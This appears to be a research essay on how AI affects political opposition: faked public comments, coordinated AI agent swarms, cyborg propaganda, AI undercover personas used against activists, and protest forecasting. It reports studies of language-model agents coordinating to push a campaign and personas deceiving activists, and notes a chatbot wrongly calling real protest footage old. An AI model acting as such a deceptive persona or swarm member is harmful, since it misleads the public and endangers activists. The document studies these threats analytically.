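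Suppose the elite gains 1 in any year in which it gets the policy it wants, and shifting opinion costs k times the square of the shift. Suppose also that 80 percent of people support policy A, but the elite wants policy B. The elite needs to lower support for A to 50 percent, since the model lets it choose when opinion is tied. If k is 20, this costs 20 × 0.3², or 1.8, which is more than the year's gain. If AI reduces k to 5, the same shift costs 0.45. Once opinion is evenly split, the elite can switch between the policies every year at no further cost.

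Kunievsky shows that when a single elite intervenes, it never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion towards one faster when persuasion is cheaper. A divided public is useful to the elite as insurance, because the elite doesn't know what it will want next year.

Competition can reverse this pull towards an even split. If two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, the rival can also easily exploit an even split, so the elite in power may build a majority just large enough that the rival won't find it worth overturning. With the same numbers, a rival who holds power for one last year will spend no more than 1 to change the policy. A majority of about 72 percent is safe when k is 20, but it takes about 95 percent when k is 5. When k is below 4, even a unanimous public is not safe. Neither elite can then lock in its policy, and the pull towards an even split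 returns.

The model fits an elected government better than a dictatorship. A dictator doesn't need a majority to pass a law, and an even split over whether he should stay in power is much more dangerous to him than 80 percent support. He would do better to divide people over language, religion or farm prices than over his rule. The public in the model is also passive. People don't notice that someone is manipulating them, and they don't drift back to their old views or rebel.

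An even split need not destroy common knowledge either, since everyone can know that the country is divided. Division might still make it harder for challengers to agree on a plan or a leader, but Kunievsky's model doesn't include an uprising, so it can't be used to test this.

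## Whether crowd size still means anything when crowds can be faked

A high view count or a photograph of a packed square brings more people out only if they believe it is real. Organizers have long exaggerated the size of their crowds, while police have played it down. AI has now made it cheap to produce a synthetic crowd, a show of mass support or opposition made up wholly or partly of AI-run accounts or generated images.

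### Why numbers persuade

Turnout is informative because taking part takes effort. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes a political leader who uses the size of a protest to judge which policy to choose. She learns nothing from extremists, who protest whatever they know in order to push her towards their side. Many moderates barely care which policy wins, so they stay at home. She learns from the "activist moderates", who protest only if what they know has convinced them. The leader therefore subtracts the number of extremists she expects from the total turnout. If she expects 5,000 extremists and would change the policy for 3,000 moderates, she would change it after a march of 9,000 but not after one of 6,000.

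Bystanders draw conclusions from crowds too. Sardoschau, an economist in Berlin, found that large anti-refugee protests in Germany mainly signaled broad support for xenophobic views, and that more violence against refugees followed. Newspaper coverage and Twitter discussion strengthened the effect. Most people learn about a crowd from such reports, which are much easier to fake than the crowd itself.

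Suppose a minister thinks it equally likely that most people oppose a new law and that they don't. If they do, there is an 80 percent chance that at least 10,000 of them will write to her. If they don't, the chance is 5 percent. A lobby also wants her to receive 10,000 messages against the law, whatever the public thinks, and f is the chance that it fakes them. The chance that she receives 10,000 messages is then

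0.8 + 0.2 × f if most people oppose the law, and

0.05 + 0.95 × f if they don't.

Because she started with even odds, her new belief under Bayes's rule should be the first number divided by the sum of the two.

| Price of fakes | Chance that the lobby fakes the messages | Her belief that most people oppose the law, after 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 93% |
| Medium | 20% | 78% |
| Low | 90% | 52% |

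The messages leave her little doubt when fakes are expensive, but she learns almost nothing from them when fakes are cheap. Silence is still informative, because her belief falls to 17 percent when neither the public nor the lobby writes, whatever the price of fakes. But with cheap fakes, that happens only about 6 percent of the time.

The lobby gains most while the minister's estimate of fakery is out of date. If she still thinks the chance of fakery is 1 percent when it is really 90, she will be 93 percent sure from nearly worthless evidence. People may well be slow to adjust. According to *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), readers still form overly positive impressions of people from their written messages, although many writers now use AI.

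### What AI changes about fake comments

Faking public support was cheap even before language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021). Apparently, 7.7 million of the fakes came from one 19-year-old college student (Government Technology, *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*). A broadband industry campaign produced about 8.5 million more. The industry group spent $4.2 million (NYSSCPA, *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments*, 2021), or about 50 cents per fake comment. At that price, the minister's 10,000 messages would have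 cost about $5,000.

Crude fakes are often easy to catch. Britain's health department received 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping, and flagged 90,835 of them as bots. Excluding those reversed the apparent balance of opinion, and four in five of the remaining respondents supported restrictions on disposable vapes, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that nearly all the flagged responses answered the same three questions and none contained written text. A simple script could have sent them. The department ignored the flagged responses, and the ban went ahead.

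Language models can remove the clues that give organized comment campaigns away. In 2026, about 51,000 people and groups had comments published on a proposed US rule for federal grants. Tech Policy Press sorted the comments, partly by looking for form letters. About 94 percent opposed the rule, and only one in eight of those came from a form-letter campaign, while almost all the supporting comments were organized. If the rule's supporters had asked a language model for 2,500 different letters, sorting by repeated text would have missed them.

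A well-written letter also used to suggest that its writer cared enough to put time into it. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that this link broke on a freelance job website. Before language models, workers who put more effort into a proposal sent employers a stronger written signal. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, more effort was associated with a weaker signal, although the average signal was stronger than before at every level of effort. Officials who read AI-assisted letters will have the same trouble telling which writers care about the issue.

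Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law requires US agencies to consider the substance of comments and does not mention their number. This gives agencies some protection from faked comments, but journalists and politicians do look at the number.

### Swarms that coordinate themselves

In January 2026, 22 researchers warned in the journal *Science* that AI could fake a whole public conversation. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

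- keep lasting identities and memories,
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content,
- adapt as people respond,
- need little human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

Older botnets were easy to spot because they repeated the same message. A swarm of AI agents could pose as a worried nurse in one forum and an angry farmer in another while arguing for the same policy, so that unrelated people seemed to agree. People who would discount a thousand identical posts might take that agreement as independent evidence.

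Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and most of the evidence they cite concerns separate capabilities rather than working swarms. They also cite a reason to doubt the harms from Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers could not detect any effect on opinions or turnout. AI makes it easier to write more posts, but those posts still have to reach people to have an effect.

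*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents can coordinate without human direction. The study simulated a social network of 50 accounts, all controlled by language models. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In one version the ten knew only their goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they reviewed their results every five rounds and agreed on tactics.

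| | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten's re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary accounts, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Nobody told the ten agents how to coordinate. They supported one another about as much when they only knew who their teammates were as when they planned together, though planning spread the hashtag further. Finding allies and agreeing on a plan are two of the largest coordination costs for a human movement. A swarm's operator can take care of the first by giving the agents a list of their teammates.

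The simulation can't show that a swarm would persuade people, because its ordinary users were language models too. The campaign also controlled a fifth of all accounts, and each version ran only three times. The campaign's posts were much more alike than those of the ordinary accounts. Detection software checks for this similarity, but an operator could tell the agents to vary their writing more.

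Ten thousand AI accounts can promise to march, but none of them will turn up, so the turnout would expose a false claim about a protest in a way that nothing would expose one about a tax bill. Real people who came expecting a large crowd would find themselves in a small one, so a movement that bluffs about its numbers may endanger its own supporters.

### Real people with AI-written words

A campaign can avoid this weakness by recruiting real people. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which large numbers of verified people post AI-written messages. An organizer uses an app to send out an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. A model turns it into thousands of different posts, each in the style of the person who will publish it. Each person then approves their post with a couple of taps.

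Parts of this system already exist. Kunst and colleagues cite leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy that describe software for profiling political targets and generating propaganda, with campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. Another platform, LogiVote, writes unique comments for its users to post and has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

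On one reading, the person who posts is a "cognitive proxy", someone who lends a name and a network of friends to a hidden organizer. The audience thinks it is hearing thousands of independent citizens when it is hearing one organizer. On the other reading, these people are "unionizing" their influence, pooling voices that advertisers and celebrities would otherwise drown out, as workers do when they bargain together. AI also helps those who have opinions but can't write persuasively. In a dictatorship, a model given the censors' rules could help dissidents phrase criticism so that it got through. The app could also publish thousands of posts at once so that, as with a system of conditional pledges, nobody had to go first.

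Kunst and colleagues think the hopeful reading is the weaker of the two. It requires that poor groups can use the tools on the same terms as rich ones, that participants can see who is behind an instruction and who pays for it, that they can really change the text, and that the operator is publicly accountable. They think commercial tools meet none of these conditions. This is a good argument about election campaigns, but the last condition doesn't suit a dictatorship, where a publicly known operator will soon be imprisoned. Rulers there could also use the tools to manufacture displays of loyalty, and they can order state employees to install the app.

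A campaign in California shows how hard these cases are to classify. In June 2025 Southern California's air pollution authority voted 7 to 5 against fees on new gas heaters. It usually gets a handful of comments, but this time it had received more than 20,000 opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. Staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about it, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Five replies are too few to show whether thousands of residents used a tool to say what they thought or someone used their names without permission, and nobody has established what the AI did. The comments may not have decided the vote, since a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. *Chevron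 Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports a similar, later dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area, where opponents of another heater rule claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay.

Even when everyone has agreed to take part, 20,000 approved posts are weaker evidence of commitment than 20,000 handwritten letters, because approving a post takes only a tap on a screen. The leader in Lohmann's model would want to know how many of those people would do anything harder.

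### When people dismiss a real crowd

Once everyone knows that fakes are common, a politician can call real evidence fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, and some then saw an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The false denial raised support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence.

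But it worked against written reports and largely failed against video. That should reassure protesters, whose best evidence is usually video, although the experiments predate today's video generators. The experiments were also about scandals, and a voter who likes a politician may want to disbelieve a scandal more than a bystander wants to disbelieve a march.

Politicians and their supporters have already dismissed genuine images of crowds as fake or old. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the people at a rally at Detroit's airport, although thousands had attended and news crews had filmed them. After the "No Kings" protests against Trump in October 2025, users of the social network X said that television footage of a packed Boston Common was from 2017. Grok, X's own chatbot, wrongly agreed with them, although the footage was new.

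Exaggeration makes real crowds easier to dismiss. Until September 2026, anyone who commented on a proposed US regulation could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the official website added that number to its public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this and raising one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had said the federal grants rule drew 500,000 comments, but the true figure was about 164,000. That was still an unusually large response, but critics could truthfully say the reported number was wrong.

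Filtering out bots also creates a danger. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may mistake real users for bots, and that false accusations can discredit them. Researchers who studied the British vaping consultation could not check how the health department identified bots. The department probably removed a crude fraud, but a ruler with the same power could remove the opposition and publish what was left as the will of the people. He could even discredit his opponents by running clumsy bots that praised them and then exposing the bots.

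### Who loses more

Challengers probably lose more than rulers when crowd size stops persuading people. A movement without money, courts or police has little evidence of its strength except how many people support it. Rulers can fake support, dismiss opposition, and keep giving orders whether or not people are persuaded.

However, a ruler who fills the internet with false praise can no longer read public opinion there, and neither can his officials. He still has informants, secret polls and access to private messages, which his opponents lack. But he can't use online praise to reassure his own side, which may matter more. A general deciding whether to stay loyal won't be reassured by a million likes if he knows which ministry produced them. Truly popular rulers lose the most, because online praise could otherwise have shown their real support.

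Faked crowds also do less damage to challengers where online numbers never counted for much. A petition may sway an elected council, but it rarely forces out a dictator. Under a dictatorship, the greater harm is to citizens trying to learn how many others share their anger. If they can't tell whether the angry people online are real, they face the problem Kuran described, in which people don't know how large a protest must be before others will join it. No study has yet measured how much this uncertainty deters people from protesting.

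### Streets, strikes and proof of personhood

Cheap online fakes should make physical protest more valuable as a signal. A ruler can pay people to attend a rally, but at $50 each, 10,000 people cost $500,000, a hundred times the 2017 price of 10,000 fake comments. The people paid may also tell their neighbours who paid them. A strike is even harder to fake, because passengers outside a closed station can see for themselves that the drivers have stopped work. People in the next city have to rely on images, though, and if the government has cut the network, they may see only a few videos, which the government can call fabricated.

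Marching is riskier when surveillance cameras can identify everyone, so each person who still marches shows more determination. But moderates are likely to stop marching first, and theirs is the turnout that the leader in Lohmann's model cares about. A ruler can then say, with some justification, that the smaller crowd consists of extremists.

Another answer is to check that online supporters are real people by requiring proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to one distinct human. In the more private designs, an issuer checks each person once and gives them a secret code. When someone signs a petition, their phone proves that it holds a valid code without revealing which one, and attaches a tag that would be the same if they signed again. The petition site can then reject duplicates, and nobody can connect the signature to a name.

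A government that issues the credentials is a problem for dissidents, because it can give them to a million invented citizens or refuse them to people it distrusts. Requiring real names would be simpler and would reduce the number of bots, but Schroeder and colleagues note that it would endanger activists and whistleblowers who need anonymity to speak. Millions of people also have no identity documents, and thieves can take over verified accounts. Schroeder and colleagues still consider stronger identity signals among the most promising defences, and suggest letting verified people post anonymously. Even a perfect identity system would not stop cyborg propaganda, because every account used to spread it belongs to a real person.

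### The 3.5 percent figure

Many activists treat turnout of 3.5 percent of the population as decisive. Chenoweth, with Maria Stephan, studied campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence between 1900 and 2006, and found that none had failed when at least that share took part at the campaign's peak. In a country of 90 million, that is 3.15 million people.

The 3.5 percent figure describes past campaigns. Few ever grew that large, and most of the successful ones were smaller. In a 2020 update, Chenoweth identified two that failed despite passing that threshold, a 1962 revolt in Brunei with about 4 percent of the population and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011, with more than 6 percent.

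The record also doesn't show that the crowds caused the victories. People who protest only after many others have done so join when a government already seems to be falling, so a huge turnout can be a result of success as well as a cause. Crowd estimates are also rough, as the dispute over Leipzig's 70,000 marchers shows, and an error of a few tenths of a percentage point can move a campaign across the line.

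The 3.5 percent figure includes only people who took part in events, so followers, signatures and AI-written posts don't count toward it. The movements in the original study weren't aiming for 3.5 percent, because nobody had yet published the number. A campaign that does aim for it may get there by making participation as easy as possible, such as by holding a single afternoon gathering in a park. A government that knew this would have less reason to fear the crowd than if the same people had walked out of work.

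## Infiltration and trust inside opposition groups

An uprising may need a huge crowd, but a much smaller group often has to plan it first. The members have to trust one another, because any of them could be an informer who secretly reports the rest to the police. *Mechanisms of Social Movement Suppression* distinguishes infiltrators, agents who join a group, from informants, existing members whom the authorities pay or threaten. A provocateur also pushes the group into acts that will discredit it.

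### What informers and provocateurs do

In 1974 the sociologist Gary Marx published a study of dozens of cases in which American police had infiltrated dissident groups. Radicals had recently stolen documents from FBI offices, and some former undercover agents had begun to talk about their work. According to Inside Higher Ed, Marx found that agents could easily join the protest groups of the 1960s, which had loose, shifting memberships, seldom screened newcomers, and mostly had nothing to hide.

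Informers can mislead a ruler by reporting things that don't exist. The Detroit police file on Martin Glaberman, a Marxist teacher and former car worker, recorded that a "Third World Liberation Army" trained in his basement in the late 1960s. Glaberman had never heard of this army, and his house had no basement. The sociologist Gary Marx thought that the more officials a government employs to find deviance, the more of it they will find.

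Besides collecting names, FBI agents gave activists false information. *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements* (Marx 1979) describes how agents falsely told activists that events had been moved or cancelled. Before large demonstrations in Chicago and Washington, agents filled in housing forms with invented hosts, and protesters made long journeys to addresses where nobody was expecting them. Such deception undermined what Little calls tactical coordination, because members can't rely on a message about where to go if they don't know who sent it.

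Provocateurs can drive supporters away. Chase, an activist who has written a book on the subject, argues that they make movements smaller, weaker and easier to defeat. Organizers can counter them by exposing them. Waging Nonviolence's *How to counter the growing threat of agent provocateurs* (2021) describes how the labour organizer A. J. Muste discovered that someone was paying a man to incite striking workers to violence. Muste exposed him, the workers stayed nonviolent, and they won the strike.

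A group that hunts for informers may also expel loyal members. William Albertson had belonged to the American Communist Party for almost thirty years when the FBI planted forged documents that made him look like an informer. The party threw him out and his friends shunned him. According to an FBI memo that Marx quotes, the affair crippled the party's work in New York State.

Even without forgeries, most suspects may be innocent, for the same reason surveillance software produces so many false positives. Suppose 50 of a movement's 5,000 members are informers. If the others correctly suspect 80 percent of the informers and wrongly suspect only 5 percent of the loyal members, they will suspect 40 informers and about 248 loyal people, so about six out of seven suspects will be loyal.

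### What the Stasi's informers did to trust

The best evidence that informers damage trust comes from East Germany, where the Stasi recruited ordinary citizens to report on their friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) puts the number of these informers at about 142,000 in the 1980s, or 0.84 percent of the population. Some other estimates are half a million or more.

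Lichter and colleagues tested whether people who had lived among more informers trusted others less after reunification. Simply comparing areas with more and fewer informers could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more of them where people already distrusted the state. But each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory, while Berlin set almost all other policy centrally. The researchers therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. They also predicted each county's density of informers from the average in the rest of its district, which removed the influence of reasons for spying specific to that county.

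Active informers made up 0.38 percent of the population in the average county, with a range of 0.12 to 1.03 percent. An increase of one standard deviation in this share, or slightly more than a third of the average, reduced people's trust in strangers by about 0.1 standard deviations, their political engagement by 0.18 standard deviations, and the share who intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points. The share of informers did not predict differences in turnout, unemployment or religion between the same neighbouring counties in the 1920s and 1930s, so the heavily watched counties probably did not differ to begin with.

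The effect on trust in strangers is small, but it appeared in survey data from 2003 and 2008, well over a decade after the Stasi was dissolved. A movement needs that trust to grow beyond circles of friends. However, the estimate covers everything that came with dense spying, including arrests, ruined careers and the punishment of relatives, so it can't show the effect of suspicion alone.

Infiltrators can weaken an organization without making its members suspicious. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches (2022), in *Authoritarian Infiltration of Organizations*, studied the Catholic Church in communist Poland, where the authorities recruited secret collaborators. They found that infiltration succeeded more where the Second World War had left the Church's local organization vulnerable. In seven surveys from 1985 to 1989, the Church had less influence on the political attitudes of frequent churchgoers where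 more collaborators had infiltrated it. Because these people still went to church often, high attendance could hide the Church's loss of political influence.

### Why size is dangerous

If each of a group's n members is independently an informer with probability q, the group has no informers with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Members | Chance of no informers if q is 1% | Chance of no informers if q is 5% |
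|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 200 | 13% | Less than 0.01% |

If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of being an informer, a group can have 68 members before it is more likely than not to contain one. At 5 percent, it can have only 13.

The Stasi's 0.84 percent is close to the value in the middle column, but police concentrate on the opposition rather than choosing informers at random, so q is probably much higher there than in the whole population. But if they put several informers into the same few groups, more of the other groups will have none than the formula predicts.

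A larger group is more likely to include informers, but this is a danger mainly to people who have something to keep secret. At the Stasi's average rate of informers, the crowd of 70,000 that marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 would have included almost 600, but they could have told the police little about the march that the police couldn't see for themselves.

### Informers that nobody has to recruit

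Police have to find a human informer, win him over, often pay him, and meet him regularly. An AI persona, meaning an invented person whose messages a model writes, needs no recruiting or wages. Once the police have the software, adding another persona should cost very little.

Suppose 5,000 activists organize in online groups and the police can afford 50 human informers, so about 1 percent of the accounts belong to informers. If the police add 1,000 AI personas, informers and personas together make up about 17 percent of accounts. The chance that a group of five contains neither then falls from 95 percent to 39 percent. This applies only to groups that admit strangers online. A second persona in the same group also adds little information to what the first one collects.

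American police have already bought such personas. In April 2025, 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported that departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for Massive Blue's product, Overwatch. The company designed the personas to talk to and gather intelligence on "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists, as well as suspected drug and human traffickers. *Police use AI bots to pose as trafficking victims online* reports that a contract with Pinal County, Arizona, cost $360,000 and had not yet led to any arrests. This is good evidence that police want AI personas, but not that the personas work or are cheap.

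The best-documented case involving exiles came to light in February 2026, when OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the user described a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad that involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Lyngaas reports in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident in the United States that their public statements had broken the law. Taiwan News adds that operators forged documents from a US county court to get social media content taken down, though they never fully carried out the plan.

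ChatGPT's known role was small. The user had it edit progress reports, and it refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, which apparently went ahead anyway. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI's lead investigator called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", so they still took a great deal of human work. This seems to conflict with the view in ECNL's *How AI is powering transnational repression* (2026) that AI has dramatically increased the scale and severity of such repression. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, want leading AI companies to help curb this misuse. But banning an account, as OpenAI did, can't stop a government from running an open model on its own computers.

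*We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) imagines the FBI getting hundreds of AI personas into the private chat groups where Americans organize against immigration agents. By the time anyone protests in the streets, the government has read their plans and is ready to make mass arrests. Ball calls this a "near-future hypothetical" but argues that all the necessary technology already exists. Even if it does, that doesn't show that any agency has used it this way.

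### Whether suspicion is enough

A ruler may not need many informers if people believe they are everywhere. One FBI directive recommended more interviews with New Left activists, partly to convince them that "there is an FBI agent behind every mailbox".

Suppose working with a group is worth 1,000 to an activist, but she would lose 5,000 if the group contained an informer. She will join only if she thinks the chance of that is below 20 percent. If she believes that 1 percent of activists are informers, she can accept a group with up to 22 other people, but at 5 percent she can accept only four. Her decision depends on how common she believes informers are, so news reports about AI personas could shrink opposition groups even where the police don't use them.

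Suspicion also takes up a movement's time. Marx notes that activists who know agents are watching may spend scarce resources on security and run their groups less openly and democratically. Cunningham and Noakes (2008), in *What if she's from the FBI?*, argue that research has focused on organizations and neglected how individual activists experience surveillance, which also harms them directly and indirectly.

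But the police learn no names from suspicion, and real informers become less useful because people stop confiding in one another. A ruler can't easily use the same informers both to gather information and to frighten people, because he should keep them secret for the first purpose, as in the Polish Church, and advertise them for the second.

Suspicion probably weakens an opposition most in quiet times, when the opposition consists of small groups that need to plan in private. It did not save East Germany's government in 1989, when people could join Leipzig's Monday marches without trusting anyone with a secret.

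### Meeting in person, vouching and small cells

The simplest defence against AI personas is to meet face to face, which a persona can't do. Meeting in person doesn't protect against human informers, and it exposes members to street cameras and phone tracking. It is also least useful to exiles, who often can't meet the people they work with in their home country.

A group can also require an existing member to vouch for each newcomer. This should lower q, although it gives little protection against the kind of informer the Stasi preferred, who really was somebody's friend. Vouching also slows growth. If each member of a group of ten brings in one person a month, and the newcomers do the same, the group has 640 members after six months. If vouching makes each recruit take two months, it has only 80.

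Small cells limit the damage when vouching fails. With q at 5 percent, a single group of 50 has only an 8 percent chance of having no informers. If the same people split into ten cells of five that know nothing about one another, about eight will have no informers on average. But the cells still have to agree on a plan. If each sends one person to a joint meeting, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten is an informer. If they don't meet, members won't know how many others are ready to act.

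No study seems to have measured how much these precautions slow real movements, but speed can matter a great deal. Nepal's Discord debate lasted only a few days, which was too little time to vouch for everyone who joined. AI tools that introduce like-minded strangers have the same problem, because nobody can vouch for the people they introduce.

### Impersonating the state

Challengers could use AI to impersonate officials, as Chinese operators did with American officials. There seems to be no documented case of challengers doing this, and the state is better able to defend itself than opposition groups are. A police officer who doubts an order can check it with a commander he knows, while a new member of a protest group may have nobody to ask. The state can also punish impersonators.

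Forged orders could have an effect even if they didn't completely fool officers, because an officer who doesn't want to fire on a crowd could use doubts about an order as an excuse to wait. But if a movement became known for forgeries, rulers could more easily dismiss genuine leaks as fakes, and officers might distrust the movement's real appeals to change sides.

Challengers have had more success by exposing the state's deceptions, as Muste and the people who took the FBI's files did. AI may sometimes help them do this. The Chinese operation became public because an official had used ChatGPT almost as a diary, which left a record with an American company, but a more careful official would have used a model that the government ran itself.

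## Forecasting protest and repressing it in advance

Informers can report only what people have already planned, and some governments want to know earlier so that they can act before a crowd forms. Event forecasting tries to use data to predict where and when people will protest. Preemptive repression means arrests, restrictions or threats that a ruler uses before a protest takes place.

### How a protest forecast works

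The best-documented forecasting system is EMBERS, which American researchers built for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. From November 2012 it forecast protests in ten Latin American countries. Its inputs included tweets, news, blogs, Facebook event pages, exchange rates and databases of past events, according to *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014). Five models each used some of this material. One searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" alongside a future date. Another predicted repeats of the kinds of protest that had recurred over the past three months.

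Each EMBERS warning gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, their reason and a probability. A separate organization, MITRE, compiled a list of protests from newspapers and compared the warnings with it. Precision is the share of warnings that match a real protest, and recall is the share of real protests that the system warned about. Raising one usually lowers the other. In the 2014 results, EMBERS had a precision of 69 percent and a recall of 82 percent. It warned about every protest in Brazil, though fewer than half its warnings there came true, while in Paraguay it missed about a third of the protests but all its warnings came true.

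The average lead time was almost nine days. But Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured lead time up to the newspaper report of a protest, so a warning sent on the morning of the protest could still count as a day early.

The matching was also generous, because a protest anywhere in the same country within seven days of the predicted date could count. Each match was then scored out of four. Suppose EMBERS predicts a peaceful teachers' march over pay on the 10th, but the march takes place on the 12th, in a different city in the same state, and turns violent. Under the simpler of two scoring rules, the warning gets 0.71 for the date, 0.67 for the place, 0.67 for the type of protest and 1 for the group, or 3.05 in total. The average for EMBERS was 3.11, which is impressive for software reading tweets, but police who relied on a warning with a score close to that could still send officers to the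 wrong city.

A forecast is useful only if it beats a simple baseline. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a baseline that projected forward the protest rate of the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher with loose matching and 1 point higher when the protest had to be within 300 kilometres of the predicted place. It did about as well as the baseline in ordinary months and better in months of major unrest. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports 87 percent precision and 79 percent recall by the third year.

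### Forecasts and baselines in 2026

More recent results are weaker, partly because the tests are stricter. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026), in *From Seasonality to Semantics*, tried to predict whether protesters would block any of six major roads in Bolivia on a given day. Their system combined the seasonal pattern of past roadblocks with news headlines, and they tested it on 1,762 days up to June 2026. For the next day, it caught 78 percent of the days with roadblocks, and 51 percent of its warnings were correct. But protesters blocked a road on roughly 40 percent of days, so warning of a roadblock every day would have been right about 40 percent of the time and missed none.

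Given one day with a roadblock and one without, the system assigned the higher next-day risk to the day with the roadblock 68 percent of the time. A standard statistical model that used only past roadblocks did so 70 percent of the time. Adding the headlines to the seasonal pattern made the probabilities more reliable, but the headlines alone were close to useless.

Two of the best-known warning systems for political violence do not forecast protests. ACLED, an organization that records violence and protest worldwide, predicts battles, explosions and attacks on civilians, and uses past protests only as an input, according to its *CAST methodology*. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run VIEWS, which predicts deaths in armed conflict.

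Even for deaths, simple baselines are hard to beat. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most models in an earlier competition lost to a forecast of no change, and that even very sophisticated ones failed to predict outbreaks in peaceful places. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the Kenya-Somalia border. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares on the map, mostly in and around places with violence the year before, but only seven squares had that many.

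Language models might do better, but the published tests used older models. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, whether conflict deaths would rise sharply over the next month in 22 countries. On a measure that combines precision and recall, GPT-4o scored 0.33, the same as answering "yes" every time, and Llama scored 0.37. A simple regression on eleven facts about recent violence scored 0.40. The regression had an advantage because the language models were given only the country and the date, but adding recent event counts made their overall scores worse. Today's models are far more capable, so these results are a poor guide to what a government could now achieve.

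A language model can also improve forecasts without being the best forecaster. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four open models on 4,974 questions that markets, crowds or statistical models had already forecast. Even the best model was clearly less accurate than those forecasts, but combining the two reduced the error by 3.35 percent. The models helped more where fewer people had contributed to the existing forecast. A government might therefore gain most in remote provinces that few of its analysts follow.

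Tests on past events can overstate how well a language model forecasts, because its training data may include the outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that instructing a model to disregard the outcome doesn't reliably fix this.

### Which protests can be predicted

Muthiah and colleagues found that EMBERS was good at predicting protests that organizers announce. These are usually the largest, since an organizer who wants thousands of people to come has to tell them where and when. Recurring protests are also easy to predict. For example, in Argentina and Chile, mothers of people who disappeared under military rule gather in the same square on the same day of the week.

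EMBERS did much worse at forecasting protests triggered by a sudden event. In June 2013, a rise in public transport fares from 3 to 3.20 reais sparked the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. EMBERS missed the start but then tracked the growth well, mostly by using announcements of the next march.

Some of its other failures would be easy to avoid now. It failed to predict the size of the protests in Mexico on 1 December 2014, the anniversary of the president's inauguration, partly because people wrote the date as "#1Dmx" and the software didn't recognize it. A current language model would recognize the hashtag as a date.

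In Bangladesh, too, the start of unrest was harder to forecast than its later course. A model described in *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events* (2024) could not anticipate a surge of riots there in 2015 because the preceding year had been fairly quiet. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) reports that a model could explain about 65 percent of the variation in the next day's protest activity during the 2024 uprising, but by then the government already knew it faced an uprising.

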